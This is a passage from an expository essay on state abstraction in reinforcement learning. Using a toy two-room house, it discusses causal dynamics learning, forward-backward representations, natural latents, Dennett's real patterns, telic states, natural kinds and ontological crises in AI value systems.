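We can remove more than noise if we assume something about the agent's goals. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes each state by a list of variables and sorts them into three kinds. *Controllable* variables are those the agent can affect, directly or through other variables. *Action-relevant* variables influence the controllable ones, but the agent can't affect them. The rest are *action-irrelevant*, and the abstraction drops them.

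The paper's example is a robot in a building with two doors and a wall clock. The doors are controllable. An obstacle that might block a door is action-relevant if the robot can't move it. The clock affects neither the doors nor the robot, so the abstraction leaves it out. The paper's method, CDL, finds these relationships from data by testing whether knowing one variable improves predictions of another's next value when the agent already knows the action and all the other variables.

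We could ignore the random digit because it has no effect on the next state. CDL drops the clock even though its current time determines the time it shows next, and a goal could depend on that time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for opening a door when the clock shows 1 pm, which could not tell when to act under CDL. They limit their claim to tasks whose rewards depend only on the variables CDL keeps, and acknowledge that an abstraction that serves every task would have to keep every variable.

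Causal dynamics learning (CDL) drops some variables on the assumption that rewards involving them are relatively uncommon in practice. But people often want something done at the right time or under the right conditions, and those conditions may be outside the agent's control. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that CDL would make a self-driving car ignore traffic lights, because the car can't change them.

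Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM) learns one causal model of the dynamics and reuses it for every task. For each task, it learns which variables affect the reward, then keeps those and everything that influences them. In one example, the first task is to move a blue block only when it is sunny, and the second is to move a green block. Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL) keeps both blocks and drops the sun, so it can't support the first task and keeps more than it needs for the second. CBM keeps the blue block and the sun for the first task and only the green block for the second.

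By the earlier theorem about causal influences, the result is a bisimulation for the task's reward. It may not be the coarsest one, because CBM keeps or drops whole variables, which can leave the matching resident with eight states instead of two blocks. In experiments, CBM still learned nearly as efficiently as an agent told which variables mattered. CBM shares a model between tasks but doesn't try to share an abstraction.

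### Compressing without merging

An agent can also keep all its states separate and shorten the description of what follows from them. This may work even when no two states have the same transitions. Suppose an environment has 100 states and two fixed probability distributions over them, p and q. Whatever the agent does, its next state comes from one of these distributions. Its current state s and action a affect only the chance w(s, a) that the next state comes from p. If these chances differ between all the states, no merger is safe for every goal. But every action value has the form

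$$Q(s,a) = w(s,a)\,v_p + \big(1-w(s,a)\big)\,v_q$$

Here v_p and v_q are the expected values of arriving in a state drawn from p and from q, including the reward on arrival. Both depend on the reward only through its averages under p and q. Two goals with the same pair of averages therefore have the same action values everywhere, so the agent needs to know only these two averages for any goal.

*Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, build on this kind of structure. The agent learns two functions from transitions without rewards. The function F assigns d numbers to each combination of state, action and goal code, and B assigns d numbers to each state that the agent might reach later. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formulas for turning a reward r into a goal code z_r and then into action values:

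$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\,r(x)\,B(x)\,\big], \qquad Q^*_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r$$

The first formula averages over states x drawn from a reference distribution ρ, such as the states in the training data. The second multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. To pursue a new goal, the agent computes the code and picks the action with the highest value, without further training or planning (*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

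If F and B represent the agent's future visits to states exactly, these formulas work for any bounded reward. An older method, based on *successor features*, works only for rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. But F and B may need long lists to be exact. With rewards on arrival, the smallest sufficient d is the *rank* of the transition table, which is the largest number of rows we can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is 2 in the example with p and q, if both distributions are in use. It is 8 in the house, and it stays 8 when adding the random display raises the number of states from 8 to 80.

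Shorter lists cannot represent every goal. If d = 4 in the original house, B compresses the eight numbers that define a reward into four, so the rewards whose code is zero form a space of at least four dimensions. Suppose B records only the room and the lamp, and all states are equally common in the data. A reward of 1 when the radio is on and −1 when it is off then has the code zero, so the agent would treat this goal exactly as the indifferent resident treats its own.

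Learning the functions introduces other errors. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent trained on a fixed set of records can misjudge actions that the records don't cover. An agent that gathers its own data needs to explore well, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. So even an agent with long enough lists may be unprepared for a goal in a part of the environment it has rarely visited.

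Some goals are not sums of rewards. A resident might have to spend equal time in each room, which depends on its overall pattern of visits rather than on the value of any single visit. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that the standard method looks for policies that always take the same action in the same state. Such a policy is enough for any sum of rewards, but other goals may require the agent to randomise. The paper gives a small example in which the best policy is to choose evenly at random, and the standard representations may fail to find it.

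These methods let the agent pursue new goals without relearning its environment, but they don't identify which states it can treat as the same. In the example with p and q, the two-number code works only because the agent still distinguishes all 100 states.

### What survives at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the structure of the world favours certain abstractions. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* starts from the claim that most details of a system have little effect far away. For example, someone across the room from a gas can learn little about its many moving molecules beyond a few summary quantities, such as temperature. If most goals concern things at a distance, agents with very different goals might all need the same summaries. Wentworth also expects a wide variety of minds, including humans and AI systems, to learn roughly these abstractions.

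In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They argued that the existing theorems did not establish the hypothesis's central claims, that parts of the mathematics needed more rigour, and that there was little experimental evidence.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved a more precise result. It concerns a *latent*, an unobserved quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that the agent can observe. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

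- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing further about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium, temperature approximately satisfies both conditions. We can find the temperature by measuring either portion, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion from those in the other. Similarly, the bias of a die is a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500.

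Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

We can prove the exact version in a few lines. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but Alice can still calculate her latent from either one and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities always agree only if both are constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since the two are independent once either is known. Alice's latent is a function of each only if it meets the redundancy condition.

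The theorem also holds approximately, with explicit limits on the error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

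This meets part of the 2023 criticism, because it gives a clear statement, a full proof and error limits. But Wentworth and Lorell report no new experiments. They cite two facts as evidence that concepts converge: children learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks develop similar representations. Both facts fit the hypothesis, but people also share many needs, and networks often have similar training, so shared goals could explain some of the agreement.

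A natural latent also doesn't always exist. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips that agree 90% of the time. Any latent that we could calculate with certainty from either flip alone must be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the flips tend to agree. Using the first flip as the latent doesn't help much, because we would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it after seeing the second flip.

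### Survival and usefulness

Even when a natural latent exists, it may not be what an agent needs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest looking for natural latents in processes where some feature of the state persists while the rest is scrambled. The two-room house is an example if its resident acts at random. Each action changes whether exactly one of the statements "the resident is in the bedroom", "the lamp is on" and "the radio is on" is true, so the number of true statements alternates between odd and even.

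After 20 random actions, someone who knows the starting state can say whether this number is now odd or even, but almost nothing else, because each of the four remaining possibilities has a probability within 0.001 of one quarter. Whether the number is odd or even is therefore very nearly a natural latent between the first state and the last. Anyone who wants to explain how those two states are connected has to keep track of it, but none of our five residents needs to.

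Which information about the house's starting state survives also depends on what the agent does. Suppose the lamp resident follows its best policy and so moves whenever the lamp is on. The lamp soon comes on and stays on, so you can't tell from its final position where it started. The radio's starting position can always be recovered, because the radio never changes. An observer comparing the house at the beginning and end would therefore find that the natural latent includes the radio, the one appliance this resident can ignore.

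The theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about everything in X₁ and X₂. A lamp resident that ignores the radio doesn't predict it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resident's four blocks contain any latent that depends on the radio. The guarantee applies to agents that already predict the same variables, and an agent's goals may determine which variables it predicts.

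Temperature supports the hypothesis better. Almost any way of dividing a gas into large, well-separated portions gives the same latent, and people can't steer individual molecules. Someone heating a room and someone storing a gas cylinder can both use temperature. When agents can sense and do similar things, many of their goals may depend on the same few quantities.

### Do interests return in the choice of variables?

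Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. This choice can determine the answer. Suppose two weather stations each record the sky and their own altitude for two days. The sky is the same at both stations but varies independently from day to day, while each station's altitude is constant and unrelated to the other's.

If X₁ is everything the first station records and X₂ is everything the second records, the natural latent is the sky on each day. If X₁ is instead everything recorded on the first day and X₂ everything recorded on the second, the natural latent is the pair of altitudes. Both are exact natural latents of the same data, but a farmer planning the week's work might want the sky on each day, while a mapmaker might want the altitudes.

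CDL depends on a similar choice, because someone has to supply its list of variables. In a simpler house with two rooms, no appliances and a clock that alternates between "tick" and "tock", the resident can move or stay at each step. If we describe the state by the room and the clock, the room is controllable and the clock is action-irrelevant, so CDL drops the clock.

We could instead describe the state by the clock and by whether the resident is "in step", meaning in the kitchen on a tick or in the bedroom on a tock. This gives the same four states. If the resident is in step, moving keeps it in step, because the room and the clock both change, while staying puts it out of step. Whether the resident is in step is therefore controllable, and its next value depends only on its present value and the action. CDL again drops the clock, but it now keeps whether the resident is in step and loses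 the room.

A resident that wants to be in the kitchen needs the first abstraction, and one that wants to be in step needs the second. With γ = 0.9, the second resident can earn 10 if it starts in step and 9 if it doesn't. If it sees only the room, and is equally likely to start on a tick or a tock, every policy earns 5 on average. The dynamics give no reason to prefer either description, since each gives a simple rule for the variable that CDL keeps.

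"Room" seems the more natural variable to us, perhaps because we can see which room someone is in without consulting a clock. Sensors can therefore make one description seem more natural for reasons unrelated to the current goal. But those sensors may have been designed, or have evolved, to detect variables that were useful for earlier goals. A reward-free method doesn't use the present reward, but its inputs may still reflect earlier rewards.

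Grouping states by identical transitions partly avoids this dependence because, like bisimulation, it gives the same groups whichever variables we use to describe the states. But it still takes the set of states as given, including how finely they divide the world and which actions connect them. It is also the method that merges no states in the two-room house, with or without the clock.

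## Is a category that depends on a goal still a fact about the world?

The lamp resident can treat K00 and K01 as the same, and the matching resident can't. It is tempting to conclude that "the same" only expresses what each resident wants and tells us nothing about the house. But this conclusion runs together three different claims:

- agents with different goals have reason to choose different partitions;
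- a partition that is adequate for one goal may be inadequate for another;
- the facts that make a partition adequate also depend on the agent's goal.

The house example supports the claims about choice and adequacy, but not the one about underlying facts. The kitchen switch changes the lamp no matter who presses it. If the matching resident ran the minimization algorithm on the lamp resident's reward, it would get the same four blocks as the lamp resident. Which states can be grouped together depends on the reward, but for a given reward the grouping isn't a matter of opinion.

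That answer is easy to give for a house whose states we have listed in advance, but less obvious for agents that have to find their own categories.

### Patterns worth betting on

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is real. He uses pictures made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form vertical bars, and random noise has changed some of the dots. We can always transmit such a picture by sending the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions may take fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

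An efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions if the noise flips 1% of the dots, about 730 if it flips 25%, and all 900 if it flips half, which leaves no trace of the bars.

The residents' categories are real patterns by a similar test. A full table of the house has 16 entries, one for each pair of state and action, and each entry takes 3 bits to name the next state, for a total of 48 bits. A table for the lamp resident's four blocks takes 16 bits, and one for the matching resident's two blocks takes 4. Both smaller tables always give the correct next block.

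Dennett's test also accepts patterns whose predictions are often wrong. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does more work. If both make money, Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong. Although people have got rich by selling astrology, it fails this test because nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns.

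Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the lamp while the resident chooses between Move and Press at random. Jones always bets that the lamp will stay as it is. He wins 75% of the time, because the lamp changes only when the resident is in the kitchen and presses. Brown keeps track of which room the resident is in and sees each action before he bets, so he always wins. Jones's division into lamp on and lamp off is still a real pattern by Dennett's standard, even though it is not homogeneous.

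This makes the test easy to pass. McAllister raised a related problem in 1997 for the philosophers Bogen and Woodward, who held that the world contains relatively few phenomena. Data exhibit many patterns, so they need a way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. For Dennett, the choice of pattern depends on the observer's needs, though he adds that evolution has often settled it already. For example, a bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

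Dennett also imagines two accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants that predict her behaviour equally well in the long run but disagree about what she will do on some important occasion. He argues, more radically, that there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs. The formal results support him when observers tolerate errors, because there can then be several equally accurate coarsest partitions, whereas exact bisimulation gives only one. So some of the indeterminacy comes from accepting errors, even when everyone has the same goal. But one of the two accounts will still be wrong about what Ella does on that occasion.

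### The observer asks and the dynamics answer

Physicists describe a gas by quantities such as pressure and temperature, and call the set of all molecular arrangements that share these values a *macrostate*. In their 2003 paper *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore ask whether macrostates belong to the gas or to the observer. If they only reflected what the observer doesn't know, an ice cube would melt because someone had lost enough information about it, which is absurd. If they were purely objective, there should be a single correct level of description, but physicists can describe many fluids accurately both by local densities and by totals for the whole system.

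Shalizi and Moore's solution divides the work between the observer and the system:

1. The observer chooses some variables to measure and predict.
2. The observer groups histories of measurements that predict the same future for those variables into causal states, as described earlier.
3. If the causal states don't match the original variables, the observer adds variables or drops distinctions until they do.

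The observer is free to choose only which variables to predict. The dynamics then determine the coarsest grouping that predicts those variables as well as possible. The minimization algorithm works the same way. The reward supplies the initial partition, and the dynamics determine how to split it.

The two methods can reach the same blocks. Suppose an observer with no reward wants to predict the lamp for any sequence of actions, and can see only the lamp and the actions. The first time the resident presses, the observer learns which room the resident is in, because pressing changes the lamp only in the kitchen. From then on, the observer's causal states are the same as the lamp resident's four blocks. The blocks group states by how the lamp will respond to actions, and wanting the lamp on is only one reason to group them that way.

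The answer also depends on what the observer can measure. Suppose the resident acts at random and the observer sees only the lamp. Just after the lamp changes, the resident must be in the kitchen. If the lamp then stays the same, the probability that the resident is in the kitchen goes to 0, then 1/2, 1/3, 2/5, 3/8 and so on, without repeating. Each of these probabilities gives a different prediction, so this observer needs infinitely many causal states to predict a two-position lamp.

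The minimization algorithm can only split blocks, while Shalizi and Moore's method can also merge them. If the house has a display with a random digit, and we start the algorithm with one block for each digit, the algorithm keeps all ten blocks. For an observer who wants to predict the digit, all ten belong to one causal state, because the current digit doesn't help predict the next. Shalizi and Moore's physical example is a litre of gas whose pressure someone measures once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that one measurement doesn't help predict the next.

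They also propose comparing descriptions by the share of each description's information that helps predict its own future, a measure that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know. For the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, measured every millisecond, they calculate 28.9 bits out of 33.3, or 87%. For the exact state of all the molecules, the share is only 50%, even at intervals of a nanosecond. They say that one description *emerges* from another if it is coarser and has a higher share.

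We can apply this measure to the house when its resident acts at random:

| Description | Bits needed to specify it | Bits that help to predict the next step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The lamp resident's four blocks | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Whether an odd or even number of the three statements is true | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Unlike the lamp resident's blocks, the division into odd and even emerges from the full description. The measure doesn't depend on anyone's goal, but the distinction it ranks highest is one that none of the five residents needs. Shalizi and Moore don't claim that emergence settles what an observer should study, and they conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions". *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) explicitly takes the user into account. It quantifies the practical benefit of a compressed description, then looks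 for the description that scores best.

### Do goals create states?

Shalizi and Moore assume an underlying set of exact physical states for the observer to group. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that a living agent typically has no true set of states to start from. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to represent the types of vehicle and whether they are free. On their account, agents construct such states from their goals rather than discovering them.

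They define an *experience* as a finite sequence of observations and actions. A goal g is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, so it specifies, for any two distributions, whether the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. A *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a class of distributions that the goal ranks equally:

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

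Here H is the set of all possible experiences, Δ(H) is the set of probability distributions over them, and ∼_g means "equally good for goal g". The formula divides the distributions into classes whose members are equally good for g.

Suppose there are six ways to walk from your home to the park. If you only care about getting there, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want a coffee on the way, they split into two telic states, one for the routes that pass a café and one for the routes that don't.

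Amir and colleagues trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that only particular things are real, and that people group them under a concept when they serve the same purpose. A thirsty person may call several objects cups because each can hold a drink. According to Dharmakīrti, the objects have no fundamental similarity except the one the drinker's mind imposes on them.

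But wanting a drink can't turn a sieve into a cup. A thirsty person cares whether an object holds water, but the object's shape and material determine whether it does. Dharmakīrti's example therefore supports the claims about choice and adequacy, but not the claim about underlying facts.

Telic states also can't replace the states an agent needs for acting. All six routes lead to the park, but a walker at a street corner still has to know which corner it is. Telic states specify which differences in outcome matter, like the initial partition in the minimization algorithm, which is set before the algorithm uses the dynamics to find what those outcomes depend on. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that telic states need not be Markov. They also assume the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation after any history, and two agents with opposite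 goals could use the same model.

An agent's experiences seem to be a starting point that doesn't depend on its goal. A complete history of actions and observations meets the formal requirements for a state, because it leaves out nothing earlier, and adding the next action and observation gives the next history. The set of histories is therefore a very detailed set of ground states, and a goal makes the description coarser. This set depends on what the agent can sense and do, but two agents with the same senses and abilities would share it even if their goals differed.

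In the rat study, Amir and colleagues concede that their account of states takes as given observations and actions, which still need explaining. They suggest that goals may shape observations and actions too, and cite research on motivated perception. Hunger, for instance, might make an animal better at telling two smells apart, but only if the two chemicals already affected its nose or brain differently. Evolution may have shaped the nose to suit the needs of the animal's ancestors, but those needs didn't determine which chemicals came from food. At each stage, a goal selects among existing physical differences. The 2025 paper takes a similar view, that an agent's senses and movements and the causal structure of the physical world limit how it constructs telic states.

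An agent's abilities can also affect which telic states are useful. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to end in a region on the right and avoid one on the left. It groups its policies into three telic states, according to whether the right-hand region is more likely than the left by at least 0.1, less likely by at least 0.1, or neither. These fixed cut-offs give well-defined groups. Ignoring all differences of up to 0.1 would not, because one policy could count as the same as a second, and the second as the same as a third, while the first and third differ by more than 0.1.

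When the right-hand region moves further away, the agent can no longer reach the best telic state with a single limited change to its policy. The algorithm then adds an intermediate telic state, ranked between the other two. This changes the agent's goal, but the reason for the change is a fact about how far the agent can get.

### Categories that suit many agents

Philosophers call a category a *natural kind* if it is in some sense a correct way of grouping things, as "proton" seems to be and "animal born on a Tuesday" does not. Realists hold that at least some facts about which kinds are natural don't depend on human minds, and anti-realists deny this. In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2015) defends an anti-realist account meant to explain why natural kinds seem objective. On this account, natural kinds are the categories that serve us well and would also serve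 agents with a wide range of other aims and abilities. They are "bottlenecks" because many different purposes lead to the same categories.

We can look for bottlenecks in the house by considering every possible resident that receives 1 in some states and 0 in the others. There are 2⁸ = 256 such residents, and 192 of them have to keep all eight states separate. To find the most widely useful distinctions, we can count how many residents need each one:

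| Distinction | Of the original five residents | Of all 256 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen or bedroom | 3 | 226 |
| Lamp and radio match or differ | 1 | 226 |

The room looks like the more natural category among the original five goals, but the two distinctions tie among all 256. Each count is a fact about the house and a set of goals, but we can't learn from the house which set to use. Franklin-Hall accepts that the range of agents is ultimately relative to us, though it extends well beyond our present aims and abilities.

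The causal structure of the environment can make the choice of range less important. Suppose the kitchen is always warm, bright and noisy, and the bedroom is always cool, dark and quiet. Residents that want warmth, darkness or quiet have different goals but need the same two blocks. Franklin-Hall argues that our universe has bottlenecks partly because many features cluster in this way. Clustering also helps natural latents exist, since an agent can then infer the rest of the features from any one of them.

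Franklin-Hall distinguishes two ways a theory of natural kinds can depend on us. The theory may mention our aims when it defines a natural kind, or it may be correct only because of something about us, such as our habit of classifying things a particular way. The theory of state abstraction depends on agents in both ways, because its definition of a correct partition includes a reward, and someone has to decide whether "correct" means preserving the model, the action values or only the best action. But once the reward and the meaning of "correct" are fixed, nobody can choose how many blocks the lamp resident needs.

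Franklin-Hall also offers a test that distinguishes realists from anti-realists, which asks whether the natural kinds would be different if humans had developed differently in an otherwise identical universe. For a realist, the kinds outside the human domain would stay the same, while for an anti-realist they might change. When we replace the lamp resident with the matching resident, the realist is right that the list of ten homogeneous partitions stays the same, but the anti-realist is right that the partition the resident should use changes.

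### Categories drawn by values

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a category *value-laden* if an agent couldn't reliably apply it without knowing a lot about what people want. Suppose someone tells a machine to cure a disease without bad side effects. The treatment will change thousands of things in the patient's body, and a complete physical description of the changes doesn't mark any of them as bad.

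Zack Davis, whose essays build on Yudkowsky's writing about language, argues in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that categories are useful because they let us infer things we haven't observed from things we have. He allows that people can choose what they want to predict, so a political map may leave out mountains because its users want to know about borders. But if a mapmaker leaves Everest off a map of mountains because his sister died there, the map is worse. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), Davis argues that people who draw boundaries for reasons other than prediction are often misleading someone, possibly themselves.

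These views are compatible if an agent uses its values to choose what to predict and uses evidence to make the prediction. The lamp resident ignores the radio because nothing it cares about depends on the radio, just as a political map leaves out mountains. If it also merged "lamp on" with "lamp off" because it found darkness upsetting to think about, it would be making the grieving mapmaker's mistake, and it would spend more time in the dark. Similarly, a machine needs to know what a patient cares about before it can identify bad side effects, but its prediction of whether she would mind losing her sense of smell can still be right or wrong.

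Yudkowsky is right that the dynamics alone don't determine the boundary between categories. Davis is also right that, once we know what matters to someone, a boundary that ignores the evidence serves that person badly.

Some categories are harder to classify because using them changes what happens. In many countries a person legally becomes an adult at 18. Before this law existed, a line at 18 would have predicted behaviour hardly better than one at 17 or 19. Now it predicts very well who can sign a contract, because banks and courts act on it. People's goals helped create the facts that make the category useful, so the claim about underlying facts is partly true. But those facts don't vary with the goals of the person making the prediction. Someone who thinks the age should be 16 still has to use 18 to predict what a court will do.

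### Carrying a goal from one partition to another

Two agents' partitions may each be adequate for their own goals and still cause trouble when one agent has to act for the other. A single agent can have the same problem when it replaces its model of the world, a case Peter de Blanc studies in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent's utility function, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is, is defined on the states of the old model, so the agent needs a new one for the states of the new model.

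De Blanc looks for a correspondence between the states of the old and new models that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. The correspondence can be probabilistic, so a new state may match one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

If the new partition refines the old one, the agent can still express its old reward. For example, a lamp resident that discovers the radio can give K00 and K01 the same reward it used to give "kitchen, lamp off". The correspondence doesn't determine whether the resident should start to care about the radio.

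A new partition causes difficulty when it merges states that the goal treats differently. Consider a new resident that receives a reward of 1 only when both the lamp and the radio are on. It needs four blocks: both on, both off, one on with the resident in the same room as that appliance, and one on with the resident in the other room. Suppose its helper uses the lamp resident's four blocks instead. If we weight all states equally, the new resident's reward averages ½ when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off.

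We can measure the loss by how much of the reward's variance across the eight states remains after averaging:

| Reward is 1 when | Blocks used by the helper | Average reward in each block | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | Lamp resident's | 1 or 0 | all |
| Both appliances are on | Lamp resident's | ½ or 0 | one third |
| The lamp is on | Matching resident's | ½ in every block | none |

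In the last row, the helper has no reason to prefer one action over another, so its user will probably notice that something is wrong. The middle row is more dangerous because the helper appears to be working. It turns the lamp on, keeps it on by moving back and forth, and expects a return of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. The actual return from then on is 10 if the radio was already on and 0 if it wasn't. Starting from K10, a helper that could see the radio would walk to the bedroom, switch it on and get a return of 8.1.

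Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because a helper that sees only the room and the lamp has to treat K10 and K11 alike. It also needs to see whether the radio is on. The resident and the lamp resident each need only four blocks, but a helper that works for both has to distinguish all eight states.
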